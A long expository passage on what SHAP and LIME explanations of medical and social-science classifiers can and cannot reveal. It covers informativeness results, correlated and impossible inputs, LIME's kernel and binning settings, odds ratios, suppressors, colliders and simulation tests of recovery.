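A reader may know something about the model in advance, for instance that it is a small tree. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what an explanation can add to such knowledge. They start with the class of models that the reader considers possible. The prediction for one patient narrows this class to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, and the explanation may narrow it further to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

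$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0,$$

where $S$ is a random sample of other patients and $|_S$ means the predictions that the models can make for them. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a set of predictions for other patients that was possible before. This is a low bar, since the explanation need not rule out much or be easy to use. Even so, popular methods fail to meet it for large classes of models:

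| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth; sums of such trees with one covariate each | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on their slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |

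Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of the gradient but prove no separate results for it. Their negative results apply to any explanation that depends only on the gradient at the patient's covariate values. LIME fits a linear model over a neighbourhood of those values, so it is similar to the gradient only when its kernel is narrow.

For SHAP, the proof uses the fact that a patient's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for cases that share at least one covariate value with the patient. If all covariates are continuous, other patients almost never share an exact value with this patient. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put a tiny box around each of the other patients, predict anything inside the boxes, and adjust its predictions elsewhere to keep the average the same, without changing the SHAP values. A tree of limited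 depth has too few leaves to do this.

This proof does not cover much medical data, because patients often share values of yes-or-no covariates such as heart failure. It is also unclear whether the result holds for boosted trees. Their depth is usually limited (to six by default in XGBoost), but the theorem is about single trees, and a sum of hundreds of small trees can be as complicated as one very deep tree.

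Günther and colleagues also show that the negative results hold for explanations of any finite number of patients, so a beeswarm plot is no better in this respect than a single explanation. Predictions have the same problem. If a tree can have unlimited depth, its predictions for a thousand patients place no limit on its prediction for the next one. Statisticians deal with this by assuming that the function is reasonably smooth or simple, and the last column of the table lists assumptions that do the same for explanations. Another solution is to report how fast the explanation can change near the patient. For differentiable functions with a limit on their slope, gradients become informative once this information is added.

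None of these negative results requires bad intentions, but it is also possible to build models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

### Predictions for patients who cannot exist

A more practical problem is that marginal SHAP, as mentioned earlier, can give the model impossible patients when covariates are correlated.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Suppose half of the background patients are men and the patient to be explained is a pregnant woman. To estimate the model's output when only her pregnancy is known, marginal SHAP keeps her pregnancy and takes sex from the background patients, so half of the synthetic patients are pregnant men. If the model's log odds for pregnant men were 4 higher, pregnancy's attribution would rise by 1 and sex's would fall by 1. No real patient's prediction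 would change, so no test of accuracy on real patients would detect the difference.

A model's predictions for such cases depend more on the algorithm than on the data. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends only on $x_1$, added a covariate $x_2$ that has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, and trained random forests on 200 cases. Where there were data, the forests correctly made almost no use of $x_2$. But where one covariate was high and the other low, their predictions varied with both. A tree has no training cases there, so it extends a leaf from one of the two nearest groups of data, depending on whether it happened to split on $x_1$ or $x_2$. The predictions of 100 neural networks were similar near the data but diverged further away.

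These errors can change the ranking of covariates. In a larger simulation, two of ten covariates were correlated and had the same coefficient as three others. With forests and neural networks, permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling one covariate's values) ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a covariate with a 20% larger coefficient. With linear regression, the ranking was correct. Hooker and Mentch did not test SHAP, but marginal SHAP uses the same kind of artificial cases.

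Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) tested this on Boston house-price data in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. One of their models, a linear regression with interactions between pairs of covariates, explained 92% of the variance in the test data, more than their neural network or random forest. For a house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but the SHAP value of the property-tax rate was $448,000. Because SHAP values must sum to the prediction minus the average, other covariates had to have large negative values to cancel it. Some of the artificial houses used to compute these values had predicted prices near −$1 million.

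The problem was much smaller for the neural network and the random forest, so it need not invalidate every SHAP analysis. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the model's predictions for the artificial cases to check for implausible values, and other researchers can do the same. This check works less well for a random forest because its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they stay within the observed range even where they are badly wrong.

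Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients if the software estimates the conditional distribution well, though it can credit covariates that the model does not use.

### How LIME's settings change its coefficients

LIME's standard software for tables draws each covariate separately, which can also produce impossible patients. A wide kernel gives those far from the case being explained more weight than a narrow one would. This conflicts with Hooker and Mentch's claim that methods like LIME avoid extrapolation because they examine the model close to real cases.

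*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the first mathematical analysis of LIME, derives exact formulas for LIME's coefficients when the model is linear. The coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes, but LIME can miss an important covariate if its settings are badly chosen.

The kernel width matters most when the model is curved. Suppose the log odds are $x^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the patient has $x=1$. The model's slope there is 2. If LIME draws its artificial values from a normal distribution and weights them by $\exp(-(x-1)^2/\sigma^2)$, the weighted values again follow a normal distribution, with its centre at $2/(\sigma^2+2)$. The best straight line through $x^2$ has a slope of twice the centre, so in a large sample the LIME coefficient is

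$$\frac{4}{\sigma^2+2}.$$

LIME's coefficient of $x$ is 1.99 for a kernel width of 0.1, 1.33 for a width of 1, and 0.15 for a width of 5. With a very wide kernel, LIME fits a line to the whole U-shaped curve, so the slope is almost zero. In LIME's Python package, the default width is proportional to the square root of the number of covariates. Going from one covariate to 25 therefore makes the kernel five times wider. If the width was 1 before, the coefficient of $x$ falls from 1.33 to 0.15, even if the model does not use any of the 24 new covariates.

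By default, the package also divides each continuous covariate into four groups of equal size, a step called discretisation. The coefficient then compares the patient's group with all the others. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 100, the model's log odds rise by 0.05 per year at every age, and the patient is 65:

| Number of groups | Patient's group | Mean age in the group | Mean age outside it | LIME coefficient |
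|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60–100 | 80 | 40 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 47–73 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 60–80 | 70 | 56.7 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 60–68 | 64 | 59.6 | 0.22 |

When LIME divides age into three groups, it misses the effect of age completely. With the default four groups, the age coefficient for a 55-year-old would be −0.67, although the predicted risk rises with age throughout. Each coefficient correctly compares age groups, and LIME's plots show the limits of the patient's group. But a reader who takes the negative sign to mean that predicted risk falls with age will misunderstand the model.

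### Additive models

The best case for SHAP is an additive model, $\hat f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$. The marginal SHAP value of covariate $j$ is then exactly

$$g_j(x_j)-E[g_j(X_j)],$$

which is the covariate's own contribution minus its average. A plot of the SHAP values for age against age therefore traces the model's age curve, shifted so that its average is zero. Impossible patients do no harm here because the contributions of the other covariates cancel out of every comparison. If a model is close to additive, all of this is approximately true.

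Both sets of negative results still apply to additive models. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof can use additive models because a single SHAP value gives one point on a covariate's curve but not the slope there. A plot of SHAP values from several hundred patients also shows the slope, as long as the curve does not change sharply between the points. Günther and colleagues show that this kind of assumption is necessary.

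A researcher can use the marginal SHAP values to check whether a model is close to additive. In an additive model, two patients of the same age have the same SHAP value for age, so the dots in a plot of SHAP value against age form a thin line. Vertical spread, like the separate clusters in the earlier example, is a sign of interactions. Conversely, if the dots form a thin line for every covariate, then by completeness the predictions for these patients are sums of one function per covariate, and the researcher could probably have fitted an additive model instead.

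## Which association would SHAP and LIME estimate if the model were perfect?

If a classifier's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the fitted model is the regression function $p(x)$, and anything true of the model is also true of the population. SHAP and LIME may still compute something other than the association a researcher wants. In one important case, though, the differences between patients' SHAP values are exactly log odds ratios.

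### Logistic models without interactions

Suppose that the true log odds are a weighted sum of the covariates, $\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$. To find the marginal SHAP value of covariate $j$ on this scale, take any group $S$ of the other covariates. Adding $j$ to the group replaces the average of $X_j$, written $\mu_j$, with the patient's own value $x_j$, and leaves every other term alone:

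$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=\beta_jx_j-\beta_j\mu_j.$$

The gain is the same for every group, so averaging over the groups changes nothing, and

$$\phi_j(x)=\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j).$$

If two patients differ by one unit in covariate $j$, their SHAP values for that covariate differ by $\beta_j$, whatever their other covariates are. Exponentiating this difference gives the conditional odds ratio.

For example, suppose a binary covariate with $\beta=0.7$ is present in 30% of patients. Its SHAP value is 0.49 for patients who have it and −0.21 for those who don't. The difference is 0.7, whose exponential is the correct odds ratio of 2.0. Exponentiating 0.49 alone gives 1.6, which is too low.

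Lundberg and Lee stated the formula for independent covariates, but it also holds for marginal SHAP when the covariates are correlated. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) likewise notes that this closed form does not depend on how the covariates are distributed.

The result extends to additive models, where the SHAP values trace each covariate's curve $g_j$. On the log-odds scale, the SHAP values for age of an 80-year-old and a 60-year-old differ by $g_j(80)-g_j(60)$, which is the log odds ratio between those ages with the other covariates held fixed. A researcher can obtain this ratio without assuming that the log odds are linear in age, which is probably the best argument for fitting a flexible classifier and then explaining it.

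LIME can also recover $\beta_j$. If it explains the log odds, keeps every covariate and does not bin their values, it fits a linear regression to a linear function and recovers the true coefficients for any kernel width. But LIME normally explains probabilities. With a narrow kernel, its coefficient is then about $\beta_j\,p(x)(1-p(x))$, which does not convert directly into an odds ratio. This is $0.25\beta_j$ for a patient with a 50% risk and $0.02\beta_j$ for a patient with a 2% risk.

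If the researcher's model is a logistic regression, SHAP adds very little. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* presents a full set of SHAP plots for such a model and sensibly tells readers in the caption to treat them as a visualization of the coefficients.

### Interactions and the probability scale

*Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting* (Orsini, Moore and Wolk, 2022) converted SHAP values into odds ratios for the association between a healthy diet and death among 47,770 Swedes. For men and women separately, it subtracted the average SHAP value for diet among people without a healthy diet from the average among people with one, then exponentiated the difference. In a perfect model without interactions, this would give the conditional odds ratio. But the paper examined whether diet matters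 more for women, which would be an interaction.

Let the true log odds ratio for a healthy diet be $\beta$ among men and $\beta+\delta$ among women, and let $q$ be the share of women. Marginal SHAP gives diet only half of the interaction and sex the other half. The SHAP-based log odds ratios for diet are therefore

$$\beta+\tfrac12\delta q\ \text{ for men}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta+\tfrac12\delta(1+q)\ \text{ for women}.$$

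The two differ by $\delta/2$ when they should differ by $\delta$, so the method halves the difference between the sexes even with a perfect model and an infinite sample.

The published numbers fit this well. Logistic regression gave odds ratios of 0.75 for men and 0.70 for women. If these were the true values, a perfect model would have SHAP-based odds ratios of 0.74 and 0.71, and Orsini and colleagues got 0.74 and 0.72 from XGBoost. They warn, however, that the two kinds of odds ratio are conceptually and mathematically different. With a strong interaction, the error is much larger. In the earlier example with log odds of $-2+x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, the true odds ratios for $x_1$ are 2.7 and 20.1, but the SHAP-based ones are 4.5 and 12.2. SHAP interaction values separate out the shared term, so a researcher can correct the error by adding the missing half back.

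Explaining probabilities instead of log odds causes a similar problem, even in a logistic model without interactions. Suppose that two independent binary covariates are each present in half of all patients and that the true log odds are $-3+x_1+3x_2$:

| | Patients without $x_2$ | Patients with $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without $x_1$ | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| Risk with $x_1$ | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Odds ratio for $x_1$ | 2.7 | 2.7 |
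| Risk difference for $x_1$ | 7.2 points | 23.1 points |
| Difference in SHAP values, log-odds scale | 1 (odds ratio 2.7) | 1 (odds ratio 2.7) |
| Difference in SHAP values, probability scale | 11.2 points | 19.1 points |

On the probability scale, the two covariates interact, so SHAP again brings the values for the two groups closer together. The differences of 11.2 and 19.1 percentage points are neither odds ratios nor the risk differences in either group.

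In the same table, the conditional odds ratio for $x_1$ is 2.7 in both $x_2$ groups. Ignoring $x_2$, the risk is 42.5% with $x_1$ and 27.4% without it, which gives an unconditional odds ratio of 2.0. The two differ because odds ratios are non-collapsible, not because of confounding, since the two covariates are independent. SHAP on the log-odds scale recovers the conditional odds ratio here, so a researcher who checks it against a two-way table should expect a different number.

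Conditional SHAP doesn't solve this, and in this example it equals marginal SHAP because the covariates are independent. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the general reason: the average of several log odds is not the log odds of the average probability. If half of a group have log odds of 0 and the other half 4, the average is 2, but the group's average probability is 0.74, which has log odds of 1.05. An unconditional log odds ratio requires averaging the probabilities before converting to log odds, whereas SHAP averages the log odds themselves when it explains a model on that scale.

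### Ranking covariates by mean absolute SHAP

Researchers usually report mean absolute SHAP values instead of differences between SHAP values. For a binary covariate in a logistic model without interactions, this average is the $2q(1-q)|\beta|$ given earlier, because a share $q$ of patients have a SHAP value of size $|\beta|(1-q)$ and the rest have one of size $|\beta|q$. A rare covariate with a strong association can therefore rank below a common one with a weak association:

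| | Share of patients | Odds ratio | $\beta$ | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare covariate, strong association | 1% | 5.0 | 1.61 | 0.03 |
| Common covariate, weak association | 50% | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The common covariate ranks first, with a value almost three times that of the rare one. This ranking is reasonable if the goal is to find which covariate accounts for more of the variation in risk across the population. But for a doctor whose patient has the rare condition, a fivefold increase in the odds matters far more than a 20% increase.

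For a normally distributed covariate with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean absolute SHAP value is about $0.8|\beta|\sigma$. Suppose that each year of age adds 0.03 to the log odds. In a sample where age has a standard deviation of 15 years, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.36. In a study of older patients with a standard deviation of 4 years, it is 0.10, although the odds ratio per year is the same. Two hospitals with perfect models could therefore get different covariate rankings because one admits patients with a wider range of ages.

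In the study of adolescent athletes, hip angle on landing has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2.21, and ankle flexibility has a value of 1.43. A reader can't tell from these values alone whether a degree of hip angle has a larger odds ratio than a degree of ankle flexibility, or whether the athletes differ more in hip angle.

### Suppressor variables

A mean absolute SHAP value can also be large for a covariate that has no unconditional association with the outcome. A suppressor variable improves predictions by removing noise from another covariate. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what SHAP, LIME and several other methods do with one. In their example, the outcome $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

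$$x_1=y+\eta_1,\qquad x_2=\eta_2,$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are correlated noise terms that are independent of $y$. The first covariate is a noisy measurement of the outcome. The second contains only noise, so it is independent of the outcome.

Let the noise variances be 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation 0.8. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ can be right 87% of the time, and one that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than a coin toss. With both, the accuracy rises to 97%. If $x_2$ is high, $\eta_1$ is probably high too, so the best classifier subtracts about $1.01x_2$ from $x_1$ before making its prediction. Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives

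$$w_1\approx0.70,\qquad w_2\approx-0.71.$$

(The true coefficients on the log-odds scale are about ten times as large but have the same ratio.) The suppressor's weight is slightly larger than the weight of the only covariate that carries information about the outcome. LIME's coefficients are proportional to these weights, so LIME would rank the suppressor first.

Marginal SHAP multiplies each weight by the covariate's distance from its mean, and both means are zero here. The mean absolute values, on the same scale as the weights, are 0.79 for $x_1$ and 0.40 for $x_2$. The suppressor therefore looks about half as important as the informative covariate, and it would look equally important if its spread were not smaller. Keeping only the top-ranked covariates would not reliably exclude suppressors, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative covariate, as Wilming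 and colleagues show.

Conditional SHAP also gives the suppressor a non-zero value. Adding $x_2$ first changes nothing, because the average prediction is the same at every value of $x_2$. Adding it second corrects the noise in $x_1$ and changes the prediction. The attribution is half of that change, so it depends on the patient's $x_1$ as well as on $x_2$.

A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero in this example. One of them, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the covariate and the model's output. The suppressor's covariance is zero because the output increases with $\eta_1$ and decreases with $x_2$ in proportions that cancel. Pattern can do this because it uses the correlation between the covariates, which the weights alone do not contain.

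### Should importance require an unconditional association?

Wilming and colleagues propose that a covariate should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (*Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2026) call this the statistical association property and argue that explanations need it for most of their usual purposes, including scientific discovery. Without it, a researcher cannot conclude from a large attribution that the covariate is associated with the outcome.

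In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model compares each patient's blood pressure with what is normal at that age. Age then gets a large attribution, although the disease is equally common at every age. Haufe and colleagues also note that a hiring model could give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove its influence from another covariate. A large attribution would then be poor evidence that the model discriminates.

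The main reply is that a suppressor is conditionally associated with the outcome. Among patients with the same high blood pressure, the younger ones are further above what is normal for their age and are more likely to have the disease. Knowing a patient's age therefore improves a prediction based on blood pressure. Logistic regression gives age a non-zero coefficient for the same reason, and epidemiologists do not usually consider that an error. Haufe and colleagues accept the parallel but conclude that linear and additive models are also harder to interpret than people think.

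The statistical association property is too strict to serve as a general rule. In the earlier example of the two coins, a method with this property would have to assign no importance to either coin, although together they determine the outcome completely. For much the same reason, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that looking at one covariate at a time is not enough.

The property is reasonable for a researcher who wants unconditional associations, but such a researcher hardly needs SHAP. To find out whether a disease is more common among older people, they can simply compare age groups. Because of suppressors, a large attribution should not be reported as if it were an unconditional association. Exact suppressors are probably rare in real data, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, but a covariate with a weak unconditional association can get a large attribution in the same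 way.

### Which methods measure which association?

Ewald and colleagues classify importance scores by the association that a non-zero score implies. Their scores all measure how much a covariate improves the model's accuracy:

| Score | How it is computed | Association implied by a non-zero score | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-covariate-in | Compare a model that uses only this covariate with a constant prediction | Unconditional | Optimal models |
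| Permutation importance | Shuffle the covariate and measure the loss of accuracy | Unconditional | The covariate is independent of the others among people with the same outcome |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Retrain the model without the covariate | Conditional on all the others | Optimal models |
| Conditional feature importance | Redraw the covariate from its distribution given the others | Conditional on all the others | Correct redrawing, but no optimal model |
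| Conditional SAGE | Divide the model's accuracy by the Shapley formula, using conditional averages | Conditional on at least one set of the others, which may be empty | An optimal model |
| Marginal SAGE | The same, using marginal averages | No clear guidance | |

A score of zero is harder to interpret because it generally rules out the association only if the model is optimal under the logarithmic loss. For scores that rely on marginal averages or shuffling, the covariates must also be independent.

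Ewald and colleagues illustrate the difference with a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals from the weather and the calendar. Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out agree on several of the six most important covariates but rank them differently. Both rankings can be correct, because shuffling a covariate that shares most of its information with others can increase the model's error a lot even if refitting the model without it increases the error very little.

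SHAP summary plots are outside this classification because they use the model's predictions and ignore the observed outcomes, but similar reasoning applies if the model is perfect. On the probability scale, conditional SHAP compares the true risk given one set of covariates with the true risk given that set and one more covariate. A non-zero value therefore implies an association conditional on at least one set of the other covariates, just as for conditional SAGE. A noisy copy, which has only an unconditional association, and a suppressor, which has only a conditional one, can both get non-zero values, and the plot doesn't distinguish between them.

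Marginal SHAP is easier to interpret in this respect. If the true risk does not depend on a covariate once all the others are known, the model does not use it, and its marginal SHAP value is zero. A non-zero value therefore implies that the covariate is associated with the risk given all the others. In the coin example, each coin correctly gets 0.25 or −0.25.

But this argument assumes that every combination of covariate values can occur. If some cannot, a model can predict perfectly for all real patients and arbitrarily for the combinations that never occur. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and neither is associated with the outcome. The model $\hat f(x)=x_1-x_2$ predicts zero for every real case, which is the best possible prediction. Yet shuffling $x_1$ triples the squared error, from 1 to 3, and marginal SHAP gives the two covariates attributions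 of $x_1$ and $-x_2$, despite their lack of association with the outcome. A model that always predicts zero is also perfect, but its attributions are zero. So when covariates are very strongly correlated, perfect models may have different marginal SHAP values.

### Starting from the question

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend choosing the question before the method. They distinguish auditing a model, where even its behaviour for impossible patients may be of interest, from scientific inference, where the model is only a means of learning about the world. For inference, a researcher should first write the question as a property of the distribution of the data, then show that a perfect model would be enough to answer it, perhaps together with some knowledge of how the covariates are distributed. The researcher should design a summary of the fitted model, estimate it and work out its uncertainty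 only after these two steps.

Their example is the relation between Portuguese and mathematics grades. The question is the expected mathematics grade $Y$ of pupils with a given Portuguese grade $X_p$, written $E[Y\mid X_p]$. A neural network that uses all the covariates $X$ would ideally predict $m(X)=E[Y\mid X]$. Averaging its predictions over pupils who have that Portuguese grade gives

$$E[m(X)\mid X_p]=E\bigl[E[Y\mid X]\mid X_p\bigr]=E[Y\mid X_p],$$

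which is the answer. Averaging over all pupils, while pretending that each has that Portuguese grade, would in general answer a different question, because pupils with good Portuguese grades also differ in other ways.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that marginal methods are inadequate for inference because they create unrealistic cases. The logistic model without interactions is a counterexample. There, the conditional log odds ratio is a well-defined property of the data, and differences in marginal SHAP values recover it exactly, while conditional SHAP would spread part of it over correlated covariates. They list conditional Shapley values as the answer to the question of what a covariate's fair share in a prediction is, but it is hard to think of a study in medicine or social science with that research question. Their procedure is sound, but it can lead to marginal SHAP if the researcher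 wants conditional odds ratios and has good reason to believe that the model is additive.

### Colliders

A conditional association can be real and still look absurd if someone reads it causally. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$:

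$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U.$$

In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, $C$ has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and $U$ is noise with standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. From these numbers, the true log odds of diabetes given both covariates are about

$$0.4\,G-0.16\,C-43.7.$$

With glucose held fixed, ten more units of carbohydrate lower the odds of diabetes by a factor of about five. This is correct, and a doctor should take it into account, because a high glucose reading after a large breakfast may be due to the breakfast, while the same reading on an empty stomach is more worrying. But a beeswarm plot would place patients with large breakfasts on the low-risk side, which wrongly suggests that one sugary breakfast protects against diabetes. The mean absolute marginal SHAP value on the log-odds scale would be about 3.2 for breakfast and 6.2 for glucose.

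Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable that two others both affect. Holding a collider fixed creates or changes an association between its causes, a distortion called collider bias. In the study of simulated kidney patients, hospital admission was also a collider, and the selection of the sample held it fixed. Here the model holds glucose fixed because glucose is one of its covariates.

In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe use body mass index, glucose and long-term average blood sugar to predict diabetes. Patients with a high body mass index are more likely to have diabetes, yet their Shapley values for body mass index tend to be negative. With three covariates, the comparison in which body mass index comes first gets a third of the weight. The other two thirds go to comparisons that hold one or both of the blood measurements fixed. Both measurements are colliders, since body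 mass index and diabetes each affect them. Holding them fixed creates negative associations between body mass index and diabetes, which outweigh the positive one. A researcher who reported these Shapley values as a list of risk factors would get the direction of a well-known risk factor wrong, even though the model and the Shapley calculation contain no errors.

Their solution, cc-Shapley, changes how the Shapley formula treats the other covariates. Where ordinary Shapley values condition on observing the covariates in $S$, cc-Shapley uses their values after an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(S)$, that sets them from outside:

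$$E[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-E[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

If someone could set a patient's glucose directly, the glucose level would no longer carry information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a value of zero. Information about breakfast still increases the value assigned to glucose, because setting the breakfast makes the glucose reading easier to interpret. In the coin example, setting a coin has the same effect as observing it, so both coins keep their importance. The method avoids crediting breakfast without going back to considering one covariate at a time.

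To use cc-Shapley, however, the researcher must know the causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, and must assume that no important common causes are missing from it. The method also needs two new models for each covariate and each set $S$, and its values no longer add up to the prediction minus the average. Martin and Haufe tested it on one real dataset, of protein concentrations in cells. For the protein PKC, the ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while cc-Shapley gave the slightly positive relation that PKC has on its own. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because nobody knows the correct importance of each protein.

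Even with a correct graph, a cc-Shapley value is not a causal effect. In the example, glucose has a large cc-Shapley value although it does not cause diabetes. Do-Shapley, another causal variant, counts only causal effects on the outcome and gives both glucose and breakfast a value of zero.

### When would marginal SHAP describe an intervention on the outcome?

Marginal SHAP does describe an intervention on the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues argued. For this to be an intervention on patients as well, the causal graph must have a special form. If the model is perfect, marginal SHAP on the probability scale uses

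$$v(S)=E\bigl[P(Y=1\mid x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where the average is over the covariates outside $S$, as they are distributed in the whole population. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called back-door adjustment, to estimate what would happen if everyone's covariates in $S$ had the values $x_S$. It is valid only if adjusting for the remaining covariates removes all confounding and does not remove part of the effect.

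The Shapley formula needs this to hold for every possible $S$. A simple graph that guarantees it has three features:

- No covariate affects another covariate.
- The outcome does not affect any covariate.
- No unmeasured variable affects both a covariate and the outcome, except through the measured covariates.

Freiesleben and colleagues similarly allow a causal reading if the covariates cause the outcome and are causally independent of one another.

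Medical records rarely look like this, because age affects blood pressure, kidney function and most other measurements, and many laboratory values result from the disease the model predicts. In the breakfast example, entering a lower glucose value into the model lowers the predicted risk, but lowering a patient's glucose would not change whether the patient had diabetes at the time of the test.

The opposite error, missing a real causal effect, is also possible. Suppose that body mass index raises the risk of stroke only by raising blood pressure, and that the model includes both. Once blood pressure is known, body mass index adds nothing to the prediction, so the perfect model does not use it, and the marginal SHAP value of body mass index is zero for every patient. Zero is the correct association conditional on blood pressure, but losing weight would still prevent strokes by lowering blood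 pressure.

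## How often do they recover associations that are known in advance?

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that produces the outcome, so they can check an explanation against the truth. SHAP and LIME usually do well in these checks when the rule is simple and the model has learned it, but they do badly on some datasets. Studies differ on how serious this is, mostly because they use different definitions of the truth.

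### How common is the practice?

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP (94%), LIME (13%) or both. Nearly all interpreted the sizes of the attributions, three quarters interpreted their direction, and 42.5% used the explanations to make claims about the outcome itself, such as what makes customers leave. This last rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125.

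Human readers and a language model both labelled the papers. A paper counted towards the 42.5% only if it never limited its claims to the model and also drew practical recommendations from the explanation. The exact threshold is unclear, because the criteria also require a severity score of 4 on a scale that ends at 3. The sentence "X is associated with higher Y" counted as misuse even if it was true. The 42.5% is therefore the share of papers that treat an explanation as a finding about the world, and some of those findings may be correct.

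### A test on 81 simulated datasets

To see how often such findings would be correct, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, one for every combination of four settings with three levels each. A dataset has 10, 20 or 30 covariates. All but one are independent, and the last has a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 with one of the others. Each case has a score, which is a weighted sum of the covariates, 0, 5 or 10 squared terms, and 0, 5 or 10 products of two covariates, with random weights between −1 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the score plus a little noise is above zero.

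For each dataset, the researchers trained several kinds of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, on 80% of the cases and kept the most accurate one. They then explained its predictions for 100 of the remaining cases and scored the explanations in two ways.

**Direction alignment** measures whether the explanation and the true function move the same way. Take one case $x$, raise or lower covariate $j$ by a few steps while holding the others fixed, and call the result $x'$. The explanation is right if

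$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\phi_j(x')-\phi_j(x)\bigr)=\operatorname{sign}\bigl(g(x')-g(x)\bigr),$$

where $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value and $g$ is the true function. If the true change is negligible, the SHAP value must also barely change. For LIME, the coefficient times the size of the step replaces the difference in SHAP values. The score is the share of cases and steps for which the explanation is right, so guessing would get about 0.5. This test is fairer to SHAP than Bilodeau and colleagues' experiment, which tried to read a direction from the sign of a single SHAP value.

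**Strength alignment** compares two rankings of the $d$ covariates with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{j}(R_j-R_j^{*})^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

$R_j$ is the rank of covariate $j$ by mean absolute SHAP in the fitted model, and $R_j^{*}$ is its rank by the same measure in the true function. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if the true order of five covariates is A, B, C, D, E, a model that ranks them C, B, A, E, D scores 0.5.

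The "true" strength here is calculated by applying SHAP to the true function. The score therefore measures whether a fitted model gives the same SHAP ranking as a perfect model, but not whether that ranking is the right one to use. In the earlier example, SHAP ranks a rare covariate with an odds ratio of 5.0 below a common one with an odds ratio of 1.2, even when the model is perfect. A fitted model that gave the same order would get a perfect score. The scores for LIME's strength alignment have the same limitation, because the reference ranking comes from applying LIME to the true function.

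On average, both methods did well on both scores, and SHAP did better than LIME at recovering directions. But the scores varied a lot between datasets, with long tails reaching down to about 0.5. SHAP's worst results were for strength, where 0.5 means a badly misordered ranking, and LIME's were for direction, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues describe the poor results as a "nontrivial subset" without giving a share, so we can't tell from their study how often the methods fail.

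Some of the failures may have been unavoidable. In a third of the datasets the correlation is 1, which makes two covariates exact copies of each other, as in the earlier example. Different models then make identical predictions, so no method, including regression, could recover the true coefficients from the data.

In another respect the test was easy, because the data contained little noise. By a rough calculation, a perfect model would typically be right about 98% of the time, and few medical outcomes are that predictable. With more noise and the same 5,000 cases, the models would probably have been further from the truth and the average scores lower.

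### What makes recovery better or worse?

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 12 XGBoost models per dataset, with test accuracies from 70% to 90%. SHAP's direction alignment rose by an average of 0.104 for every five-percentage-point increase in accuracy. This is a large increase, since the score can only range from about 0.5 to 1. The researchers conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation.

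High predictive accuracy is necessary only when there is little noise. A model with 70% accuracy has clearly missed much of the true function if a perfect model would reach 98%, but it may be close to the best possible if the outcome is noisy. In Wang and colleagues' own introductory example, which simulated people deciding whether to download an app, XGBoost predicted the decisions with only 72% accuracy. They traced this largely to the noise, and with different noise the same procedure reached at least 98%. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is wrong.

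High accuracy did not ensure that a model's covariate ranking was correct. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues also collected ten of the best models, with accuracies within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset with 20 covariates, the same covariate ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. This was an extreme case; on average, a covariate's rank varied across the ten models by about 10% of the number of covariates, or two places out of 20.

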